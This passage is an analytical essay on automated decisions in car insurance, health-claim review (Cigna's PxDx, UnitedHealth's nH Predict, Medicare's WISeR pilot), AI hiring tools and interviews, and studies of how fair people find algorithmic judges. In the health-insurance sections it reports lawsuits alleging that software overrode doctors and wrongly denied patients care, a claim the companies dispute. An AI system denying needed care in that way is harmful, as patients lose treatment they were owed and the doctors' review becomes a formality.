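How much she gains depends on the form of the exception, which the model act does not specify. Texas Legislature's *Credit Scoring and Credit Information* has the insurer either consider only the credit information that the event did not affect or assign a neutral score. Under the first option, her insurer would ignore the late payments and she would presumably return to $470. A neutral score might put her with the fair-credit customers at $701. Both outcomes count as an exception, but they differ by $231 a year. CEJ (2009), a consumer group, objected that the model act uses "neutral credit score" for people with little credit history without defining it.

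In Michigan, her exception would last one year, after which she would have to apply again. Other states require less of insurers, and in Illinois they need only "review and consider" an exception, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Extraordinary life events*. The model act lets each insurer decide whether to demand documents, and gives customers no new right to sue if the insurer refuses an exception.

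The exception's effect on accuracy depends on why low scores predict claims. If the reason is that careless people tend to have low scores, the exception gives a more accurate price to a careful driver whose score fell because she lost her job. If the reason is that people short of money claim for small losses, she may well claim more often for a while, and the exception makes other customers pay for her bad luck. Legislators could reasonably want the exception in either case, but it conflicts with actuarial fairness only in the second.

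The procedure gives the customer a limited hearing. She can tell her side, and the insurer has to answer. But her circumstances must fit the list, or she must persuade the insurer to add to it, so a woman who fell behind because she was supporting a friend through cancer is not entitled to an exception. The model act also doesn't require a human to read the letter. When a case clearly fits a category, software could probably compare the dates as well as a clerk. The friend's cancer is harder, because somebody has to decide whether it is close enough to the listed events to deserve the same treatment.

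### From a flag to a denial

Health insurers decide what to pay either before treatment, if the doctor has to request approval (prior authorisation), or afterwards, when the doctor or hospital sends a bill. Both requests carry codes for the patient's condition and treatment, which software can check against the insurer's rules.

If the requested test and the patient's condition match the insurer's coverage rules, the software may approve the request at once. If the insurer doesn't cover that test for that condition, the software can flag the request for an employee to review. More complex programs predict how much care a patient will need and recommend when to stop paying. An insurer may let the software deny a request by itself or have a doctor sign the denial. With the signature, the system formally counts as decision support, but a doctor who signs hundreds of denials without reading them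 adds very little to the software's answer.

### Cigna and PxDx

The insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx that compares procedure codes with diagnosis codes. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents and interviews with former executives that company doctors were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them.

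Customers sued Cigna in California, alleging that PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. Cigna has answered that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no artificial intelligence, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services, and that it denies nobody care because the review comes after treatment. PxDx therefore doesn't stop patients from getting tests, but they may still have to pay for them if their claims are denied.

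Cigna and the plaintiffs disagree about whether a doctor's click amounts to the medical review that Cigna owed its customers, though neither disputes that the tool exists. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). No trial has yet decided whether the denials were unlawful.

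### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns a prediction about the patient, more like the risk scores used in bail. The company's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the American government's health insurance for older people.

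Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and others sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company let a program called nH Predict override the advice of patients' doctors. Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

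UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says the program is a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. If so, nH Predict is decision support, and what matters is how free staff were to depart from it. According to Potter's newsletter, HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

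For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could make almost no allowance for someone who lived alone or was healing slowly. If it applied to the average across patients, a case manager could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays. In Dane County, the judge could reject a recommendation without having to make up for it in the next case.

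The courts have not decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. Those claims do not depend on any general right to a human decision. The plaintiffs argue that their policies promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians, and that UnitedHealth used software instead. Potter reports that the company has since had to turn over internal information.

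### What appeals can reveal

The 90% "error rate" often mentioned in reports of the case comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are right, they do not establish that 90% of all the denials were wrong.

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, v the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of the other denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a correct denial, the error rate among all denials is

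e = av + (1 − a)u.

The records include the share of denials that were appealed and the share of those that were overturned, but not the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Allegedly, 0.2% of denials were appealed and 90% of those were overturned. These figures barely narrow the possible error rate, which could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to almost 100%, if every one was wrong.

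National figures only slightly narrow the possible share of denials that were wrong. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023 and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Taking 12% and 80%, the share of all denials that were wrong is between 10% and 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

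Assuming that u is close to v would be risky, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors probably appeal more often, which would make the success rate misleadingly high. But some of the patients most harmed by a denial may be too ill to appeal. A successful appeal also doesn't necessarily mean the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have supplied a document missing from the original request, or the insurer may have given in because a dispute would cost more than the treatment.

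Potter's newsletter suggests that the algorithm may be working as designed, because its errors overwhelmingly deny necessary care. Appeals are poor evidence for this. Patients have no reason to appeal when an insurer wrongly approves treatment, so appeals uncover only wrongful denials, however the software works. The national figures also don't separate denials that involved software from those that didn't. Federal investigators found that insurers eventually approved about 95% of appeals over nursing facility stays, and 97% of those where naviHealth had processed the request. This small gap gives little reason to blame naviHealth's program in particular.

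The figures are much better evidence about the right to contest. Reviewers changed the decision in at least four out of five appeals, often perhaps with more information about the patient. About 2.8 million denials in 2023 were never appealed. Because few patients appeal, appeals are an unreliable way for an insurer to catch its mistakes.

### The case for automating claims

None of this means that a human should handle every request. Spending ten minutes on each of the 50 million requests in 2023 would have taken reviewers more than 8 million hours, or a year of full-time work for over 4,000 people. Customers would pay for the reviewers through their premiums, and patients would wait longer. Someone who needs a scan this week is better off if software approves it instantly than if a person considers it carefully and approves it next month.

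Software also treats identical requests the same way, whereas two reviewers may disagree about the same patient, and one reviewer may be stricter late in the afternoon. This consistency is an advantage only if the cases are alike in the ways that matter, including ways the codes leave out. It also means that an error in the rules will affect every patient they apply to.

Software probably has its clearest advantage in detecting fraud. If a clinic bills for 30 hours of therapy in one day, each claim may look ordinary, but a program that adds up the hours will detect the excess, which a person reading the claims one at a time will miss. The insurer can then investigate the clinic without refusing treatment to any patient.

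Speed and cost are stronger reasons to automate approvals than denials. Insurers approved about 94% of the requests in 2023, so software that could only approve requests might handle most of the work, leaving a far smaller staff to decide the 3.2 million that were denied. Hardly any patients would want a hearing before an approval. Some recent laws require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses care. Insurers would still lose some money on requests that the software wrongly approved.

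### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The American government is trying a version of this division of labour in Medicare, its own insurance programme. Traditional Medicare has used prior authorisation sparingly, with fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, or about one for every hundred beneficiaries. In January 2026 it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The agency that runs Medicare hired technology companies to screen requests for a short list of services that it considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The pilot excludes emergency care.

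A doctor in one of these states can ask for approval in advance, or give the treatment and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. The companies use artificial intelligence to sort the requests, but a licensed clinician must confirm any recommendation to refuse. Formally, then, no patient loses cover through an automated decision, but the PxDx dispute is a reason to ask how long the clinician spends on each file and whether she reads the doctor's notes or only the software's summary.

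The companies' pay is also a worry because each receives a share of the spending its reviews prevent, so it earns more when its clinicians refuse more. Medicare intends to limit this incentive by auditing the companies and adjusting their payments for quality. Bail judges who detain too many people may also have poor incentives, as Albright's work in Kentucky suggests, but their pay does not rise with the number of people they detain.

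## What happens to applicants when software conducts or scores the job interview?

Unlike a patient whose insurer refuses to pay, a job applicant usually has no contract to point to. The employer can reject her without giving a reason or even replying, and she may never learn whether a person read her application.

### From CV to offer

Employers can use software at several stages of hiring, starting with sorting CVs. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) describes three tools that the American company Workday makes for this stage. One compares the skills on a CV with those in the job advert, another rates how well the whole application fits the job, and the third searches the employer's files for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Recruiters may then read every application or only those near the top of the list.

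Some employers next ask for a recorded video interview. The applicant answers fixed questions alone on camera, and a recruiter or a program assesses the recording later. Nobody can ask her what she meant by an answer. In a live interview, an AI voice agent can ask follow-up questions. As Jabarian and Henkel (2025) explain in *Voice AI in Firms*, speech recognition turns her words into text, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) composes a reply, and a speech system reads it aloud.

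A recruiter or a program then rates the answers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that a fluent automated conversation can still reward a communication style unrelated to the job. A human usually makes the final choice, but may see a machine's score while deciding. Jabarian and Henkel cite research by Avery and colleagues in which recruiters' assessments changed once they could see AI scores.

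### Does anyone read the rejected applications?

Most employers now seem to use AI somewhere in hiring, but surveys differ on whether a human looks at the applications that fail. In a 2026 Resume Genius survey, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 19% of hiring managers said AI screens out some candidates using rules set by humans, and only 6% said it can advance or reject people with limited human review. But WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers say AI automatically rejects applicants before a human has reviewed them.

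The second figure comes from a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American personnel staff, reported in MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*. The surveys' wording may explain part of the difference. A manager whose system rejects everyone without a driving licence could agree that AI rejects people automatically and still feel that humans are in charge. Both surveys also come from companies that help people write CVs and have something to gain when job seekers worry about software.

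Applicants rarely see how an employer reached its decision, so their reports cannot establish how often a human was involved. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment with about 1,900 online participants, 74.9% said that AI had evaluated them before. That figure is probably a better measure of what people believe than of what employers do. The surveys are consistent with a human normally choosing among the applicants who pass screening, but they don't show how many of the rejected applicants a human ever sees.

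### A voice agent in the Philippines

The most direct evidence on the interview itself comes from an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. An AI voice agent was to interview 40,103 of them, human recruiters were to interview 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 could choose between the two.

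The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI agent said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to make an offer. If a human had conducted the interview, that person made the decision.

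| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The agent raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. For every 1,000 applicants, this means about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job after a month. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, 48% expected lower retention with the agent, and only 13% expected higher.

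The gain came from recruiters making more offers and more of the people who accepted them starting work. Those who started were no more likely to stay if the agent had interviewed them. Dividing the number still employed by the number who started gives 82% in both groups. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

The 12% increase in offers depends on how this firm hires. Its clients need a constant supply of staff, so recruiters can make an offer to anyone above a certain standard. An employer with one vacancy will make one offer however good the interviews are, so one applicant's better interview reduces another's chance of getting the job. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice agents are probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. The paper discloses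 that he accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended.

### Who listened and who decided

The voice agent seems to have given applicants more of a chance to speak. In the transcripts, its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the human recruiters. The recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace, while the agent did so in about 7% of its interviews. Stopping early may be sensible when an applicant clearly can't take the job, but it also ends her chance to explain.

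However, recruiters relied less on interview scores when making offers if the agent had conducted the interview, even though they scored the agent's interviews slightly higher than their own. Among people who applied in person and spoke to a human, an interview score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of an offer 9 percentage points higher. Among those who spoke to the agent, the difference was about 4 points. After Jabarian and Henkel adjusted for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs, the figures were 10 and 7. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test when the agent had conducted the interview, perhaps because they trusted a conversation less when they hadn't taken part in it.

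The experiment therefore both replaced the human interviewer with a machine and had the hiring decision made by someone who did not take part in the interview. Some of the effects could have appeared if one recruiter had conducted the interview and another had made the decision from the recording.

Humans made the hiring decisions in every group of the study, and the agent told applicants so. The results support the view that software can gather what an applicant has to say, at least for this kind of job, but they are not evidence that applicants would do as well, or be as content, if software also chose whom to hire. Some applicants also rejected the software as an interviewer, with 5% ending the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Technical faults affected another 7%.

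### Why most applicants chose the agent

Of the applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78% picked the software agent over a human. A human made the decision in either case, so they were choosing only whom to talk to. Their choices suggest that people don't always want to be interviewed by a human.

Convenience may explain much of the result. The agent was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation. When remote applicants failed to choose in time, the agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have encouraged some to continue with it. Of the remote applicants, 82% chose the agent, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them. The time saved did not last, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. Among remote applicants who eventually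 started work, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one.

The choice of interviewer can also reveal something about the applicant, since those who chose the agent scored lower on average on both the language and the reasoning test. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who modelled what happens if employers notice such patterns. In their model, employers that ignore the choice hire more people, including more poor matches. Employers that take it into account hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than they would with a randomly assigned interviewer. This remains true even when applicants know that their choice counts.

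A right to choose a human could therefore hurt some applicants. In the Philippines, the employer would have had reason to think better of applicants who asked for a human than of those who asked for the machine. The reverse might be true elsewhere, for example if people with poor records asked for a human because they hoped for more leniency. Hiding the choice from the recruiter would remove the problem, and PSG did this for remote applicants.

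### How good are human interviewers?

Many interviews by humans predict job performance poorly. Jabarian and Henkel, citing a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues, write that recruiters are worse at detecting talent in unstructured interviews, where they ask whatever they like, than in structured ones with set questions. They also cite Kausel and colleagues (2016), who examined how unstructured interviews can make recruiters overconfident and so worsen their hiring decisions.

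It may seem odd that extra information could do harm. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Interview impressions have a correlation of only 0.2, and the two measures are unrelated to each other. If a recruiter puts both on the same scale and gives them equal weight, the combined rating has a correlation of

(0.5 + 0.2)/√2 ≈ 0.49,

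which is slightly worse than using the test alone. Weighting each measure by its predictive value would raise the figure to √(0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.54. So even a weak interview can help, but only a recruiter who knows how weak it is will benefit. If the impression were pure noise, equal weights would reduce the correlation to 0.35.

The human recruiters in the Philippines already had a guide, so the agent did better than interviewers who had more structure than many employers require. In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the agent's advantage largely to consistency, since it varied less from one interview to the next while still responding to each applicant. This somewhat weakens the case for a human interviewer. A recruiter who is free to pursue an unexpected answer can take an applicant's circumstances into account, but can also be swayed by a shared hobby or a dislike of her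 accent.

Human recruiters may also discriminate. In PSG's survey of applicants, 5.98% of those with a human interviewer felt that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 3.30% of those with the agent. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and the 5.98% represents only 22 people. Applicants could also report only the discrimination they noticed. Humans made the job offers in both groups, and a recruiter who prefers men might be polite in the interview but act on that preference when making offers.

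### Two years spent caring for a parent

A woman applying for a call-centre job may have left work for two years to look after her father, who has since died. Her CV would show the gap but perhaps not the reason.

How a CV filter treats the gap depends on its design. If the employer has set it to reject anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, it will reject her even if she adds a line about her father. A program that only compares skills may ignore the gap. A program that learns from past hiring is harder to predict, because much depends on what it estimates. If it estimates whether a recruiter would hire her, and recruiters hired 15% of applicants without a gap but only 5% of otherwise similar applicants with one, her score will be 0.05 instead of 0.15. The score would then repeat the recruiters' past preference, whether or not people with gaps are worse at the job.

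An employer could train the program on job performance instead, but it has performance records only for people it hired. If it hired few carers, the program has little data on how carers perform. Bail courts similarly have no record of how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released.

An AI interviewer could ask her about the gap, because PSG's guide tells recruiters to tailor their questions to gaps in employment and the agent follows the same guide. She can then say that she was caring for her father and that he has died. But the agent can't decide whether that explanation is enough. A recruiter has to find it in the recording or transcript later, and may give the interview less weight than one he had conducted himself. If the agent doesn't ask whether she still has caring duties and she doesn't mention it, the recruiter must guess or call her back.

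A human interviewer could ask the applicant at once why she stopped working and respond to her answer, but might not be sympathetic. PSG's recruiters rate each applicant's "risk of attrition", the risk that she will soon leave, and family obligations are among the main reasons its hires quit. A recruiter who learns that she stopped working because a relative was ill may respect her for it, or may conclude that she will leave again when another relative falls ill.

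The carer is in a weaker position than the car insurance customer who lost her job. The customer could at least write to ask for an exception, but the carer can ask for an exception to a CV filter only if the employer provides a way to do so.

### Mobley v. Workday

Gaps in employment are also at issue in the best-known American lawsuit over automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. He says employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. They can therefore win by showing that the tools disadvantage protected groups, without proving intent.

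The judge, Rita Lin, has let most of the case continue. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in 2024 she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but held that Workday could be treated as an employer in the case. On 22 June 2026 she allowed the disability claims to proceed. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), one alleges that the software relies on "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, which can put disabled people at a disadvantage without any mention of disability. The ruling means only that the claim is good enough to be heard. The claim might not help the carer, since her gap was due to her father's illness, not her own.

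Lin has not yet decided whether the applicants can keep suing as a group. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a collective age discrimination claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes that could include millions. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group bringing the age claim. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

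Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses which tools to switch on and that recruiters decide whom to reject. UnitedHealth defended nH Predict in much the same way, and both defences depend on what the humans did with the software's output. Recruiters' freedom to open low-scoring applications means little if they never opened them.

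Workday also says that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed tools and from nearly 500 that had not. If this is correct, many of the rejections that applicants blame on Workday's AI did not involve these tools. But this is weak evidence that the tools are harmless, because most applications fail at any employer. A proper test would compare the rejection rates of similar applicants with and without the tools. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap, since Workday says the data their expert received contain no ages.

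To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her. Few applicants could know this. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* cites experts who think that lawsuits over such tools are rare partly because many applicants do not know that employers use them. Even if the plaintiffs won, a human would not necessarily make the decisions, because Workday could correct the software instead.

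The disability claims in Mobley concern screening, but voice interviews can create other difficulties. Jabarian and Henkel note that an agent must handle differences in accent and speed of speech, and that errors make it harder for recruiters to evaluate the interview. An agent might interrupt an applicant with a stammer when she pauses, or transcribe her answers incorrectly, and a recruiter who reads only the transcript could take the mistakes for hers. A deaf applicant may be unable to take part without captions or another format. An average gain across 40,000 interviews does not rule out serious losses for small groups like these. Some of these applicants may have no practical alternative to a human interviewer.

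## Do people find human decisions fairer?

Most applicants in the Philippine experiment chose to talk to a machine, but they knew that a human would decide whether to hire them. People may feel differently when the machine also makes the decision. Psychologists who study courts had already found that people rate a procedure as fairer if it gives them a chance to speak, which is known as the voice effect. This matters in practice because people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether the effect holds when the judge is an algorithm.

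### A day in robot court

In September 2020, 1,710 Americans, sampled to resemble the national population, each read one of three short stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter because a bank teller died of a heart attack after he waved a gun at her. The decision goes against him in all three stories.

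The researchers randomly varied three features of the story. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. If the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the story said this let the algorithm assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

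Ratings were 0.47 points lower on average when the algorithm decided. A hearing raised them by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. A second experiment, in March 2021, tested only the bail story with 5,086 people. The gap was 0.58 points, and the benefits of a hearing and of clear reasoning were almost the same. The averages below come from the regression results for that experiment.

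| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

The gap is moderate, at about a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was roughly 1.8 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who read about the human judge would give a higher rating than a random person who read about the algorithm about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

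John lost whether or not he had a hearing, so getting out of jail can't explain why participants rated the procedure higher when he had one. But they may have thought a hearing made the decision more likely to be correct, so the result doesn't prove that they valued his chance to speak for its own sake. The voice effect may also be larger than the measured 0.3 points, because around a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing.

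### Can a better procedure make up for the machine?

Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means giving an algorithmic court enough procedural safeguards to make up for the lack of a human. On average, a hearing and clear reasoning together add 0.58 points to the fairness rating, the same as the gap between human and algorithmic judges in the second experiment. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A hearing alone was not enough, because the algorithm with a hearing still scored below the human without one (see table).

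This comparison favours the algorithm because it sets a good automated procedure against a poor human one. If both courts offer a hearing, the gap in perceived fairness remains. But some human procedures are poor. Utah's first decisions about release, for example, involve no hearing. A court that can't afford to give everyone a hearing before a judge might be able to afford one before a machine. These results suggest that the public might not think defendants had lost much, though the defendants themselves might disagree. The court could also win approval by giving them a human hearing.

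Chen and colleagues conclude that a hearing before an algorithm adds about as much perceived fairness as one before a human, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the first experiment, a hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.47 points and the algorithm's by only 0.13. In the second, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but both favored the human. An average that gives more weight to the larger experiment puts the human's advantage at about 0.17 points, with a standard error of 0.09, which is right on the border of significance. People clearly see some value in a hearing before an algorithm, but they may value it less than one before a human.

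### Why the algorithm scored lower

The participants also estimated how often the decision-maker was right, and rated whether it had considered all the relevant facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much of the gap each belief explained. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, thoroughness for 27%, understanding of John's perspective for 12%, and John's sense of having a voice for only 2%.

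If these figures are right, people prefer a human judge largely because they expect better decisions, and many of them could come to accept an algorithm with a proven record. That would weaken the claim that the public already values a human hearing for its own sake. But the method depends on a strong assumption, because the researchers could randomly assign the judge but not what people believed about the judge. Someone who simply dislikes robot judges may rate them low on every question. The researchers adjusted for people's trust in legal authorities, which deals with only part of this problem. Even if the shares explained by the four beliefs can be added together, almost 30% of the gap remains unexplained, and some of that may be a simple preference for a human.

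Participants read in the bail story that both judges predicted risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". Those who read about the algorithm seem to have believed this less. Their doubt might be prejudice or reasonable caution about a claim that sounds like a sales pitch.

### What people say they would lose

Interviews show more fully what bothers people, though the best-known ones took place before today's conversational systems. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about decisions a computer had made, including on loans, promotions and car insurance. In one case, a 35-year-old driver called Sarah had been in one accident, which was not her fault. The computer denied her the cheapest premium, with the explanation that Claire, a past customer with similar habits, had crashed within a year.

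Several participants objected to this sort of reasoning because what happened to one person need not happen to another. Others noticed that the computer lacked information. One pointed out that a man who had failed to repay a loan might have become terminally ill. Another disliked having "no sense of negotiation". But some accepted the decisions, especially when the person could have acted differently. One thought a driver with many accidents deserved to pay more unless he had been unlucky.

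These complaints resemble the reasons philosophers give for wanting a human decision-maker, but the study didn't include one for comparison. An employee who priced Sarah's insurance from the same table would have ignored the same facts. Binns and colleagues also dropped a standard question about whether people had been able to express their views, partly because early participants found it hard to apply to a computer. The study is therefore better evidence of what people dislike in statistical judgement than of whether a human decision-maker would fix it.

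It also tested whether explanations help. In an online experiment with 325 people, each of whom saw one style of explanation or none, the style made little difference. In another experiment, 65 people saw four explanations of the same refusal. They tended to think worst of the comparison with a similar past customer, and better of an explanation that said what would have changed the result, which someone who has been turned down can at least act on.

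For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States in late 2019. Participants discussed software for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and recognising faces for the police. They generally expected AI to be fast and consistent, but thought it followed rigid criteria and couldn't judge anything hard to specify.

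The most original idea in the study is "negotiability", the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria. People who appeal usually argue that the decision was wrong, while people who negotiate may accept that it was correct under the rules and ask for leniency anyway. An American participant gave the example of a family facing huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree. A British jobseeker wanted to be able to tell an employer that he lacked some of the required skills but would learn them within a month.

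Participants also saw an advantage in human inconsistency. Two Americans described calling a company and getting different answers from different employees, which gave them a second chance at the answer they wanted. A German worried that if every employer used the same AI, a thousand applications would produce a thousand rejections. A rejected applicant has good reason to want inconsistency, but it is less obviously fair. One customer may be refused what another was given, and confident people probably negotiate better than shy ones. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that institutions often automate to remove this variation.

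Most of the team worked for Google or the market research company Ipsos. Small group discussions also can't show how common a view is, and the participants were describing the AI of 2019. Someone who has since told a chatbot about a personal problem and received a sympathetic reply may no longer think of software as cold, regardless of how it uses the information.

### When people would rather have the machine

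Participants in the same workshops saw no need for a human in some cases. One thought that a camera could issue a ticket for running a red light, because nobody could dispute the facts. Another felt the same about a car photographed in a no-parking zone. For a suspected stroke, many wanted whichever system was fastest and most accurate, even if it couldn't provide an explanation. A Finnish participant said that a good explanation wouldn't console a patient who had already died.

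People did not always want more accuracy, however. When the workshop discussed police use of face recognition, one American preferred a system that was right only 75% of the time, because people would trust it less and wouldn't treat its results as evidence. This could reduce automation bias, but the system would also wrongly identify more people.

Chen and colleagues cite other studies in which people trusted a computer's advice over a human expert's on objective tasks. If the type of task matters, the gap should have been smaller for John's camera refund than for his prison sentence. The estimates fit that pattern, at 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but they are too imprecise to establish a difference. The researchers took the lack of a clear difference as a sign that higher stakes don't strengthen the preference for a human, though a larger study might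 find that they do.

### Is distrust of machines a bias?

In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people often prefer humans to machines that perform better, and that this preference does serious harm. In the medical studies he cites, patients were less willing to book an appointment for a diagnosis by a robot and would pay significantly more for a human. Some preferred the human even after learning that the human was less effective. His other main example is driving. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor shut the programme down. The governor announced no comparable change of policy for human drivers, who were involved in crashes that killed 1,010 people on Arizona's roads in 2018.

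The medical studies are more persuasive than the accident figures Woods cites, because patients in some of those studies knew that the machine was better and still turned it down. Tesla reported one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, against a national average of one for every 492,000 miles. But a human driver supervises those cars, and the national average includes older vehicles and every kind of road.

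Choosing a human doctor who is less effective than an algorithm is irrational if a patient cares only about recovering, but a patient who also wants someone to talk to about her diagnosis may be giving up some accuracy for something she values more. Woods accepts that human doctors could be a net gain for patients who feel that doctors treat them with dignity. He adds that implicit biases can lead doctors to miss diseases in underserved patients that an algorithm would detect, so a general preference for human doctors could hurt the patients they already treat worst.

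Woods's argument is strongest against distrust that rests on a factual error. The robot court experiments suggest that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explain more than half of the fairness gap. Where those beliefs are false, better information should change people's minds, and a law based on them would deprive the public of better decisions. His argument is weaker in the case of a defendant who understands that the algorithm is accurate on average but wants to explain why he missed court.

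### How little human involvement is enough?

Most proposals for AI in courts would leave the final decision to a human. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants. The experiments compared decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Human review removed the fairness gap, even when the reviewer barely examined the case. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people viewed decisions by a human and an AI together much as they viewed decisions by a human alone.

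The gap disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among black liberals, who may have worried more about what the algorithm had learned from past cases and doubted that a quick human check would correct it.

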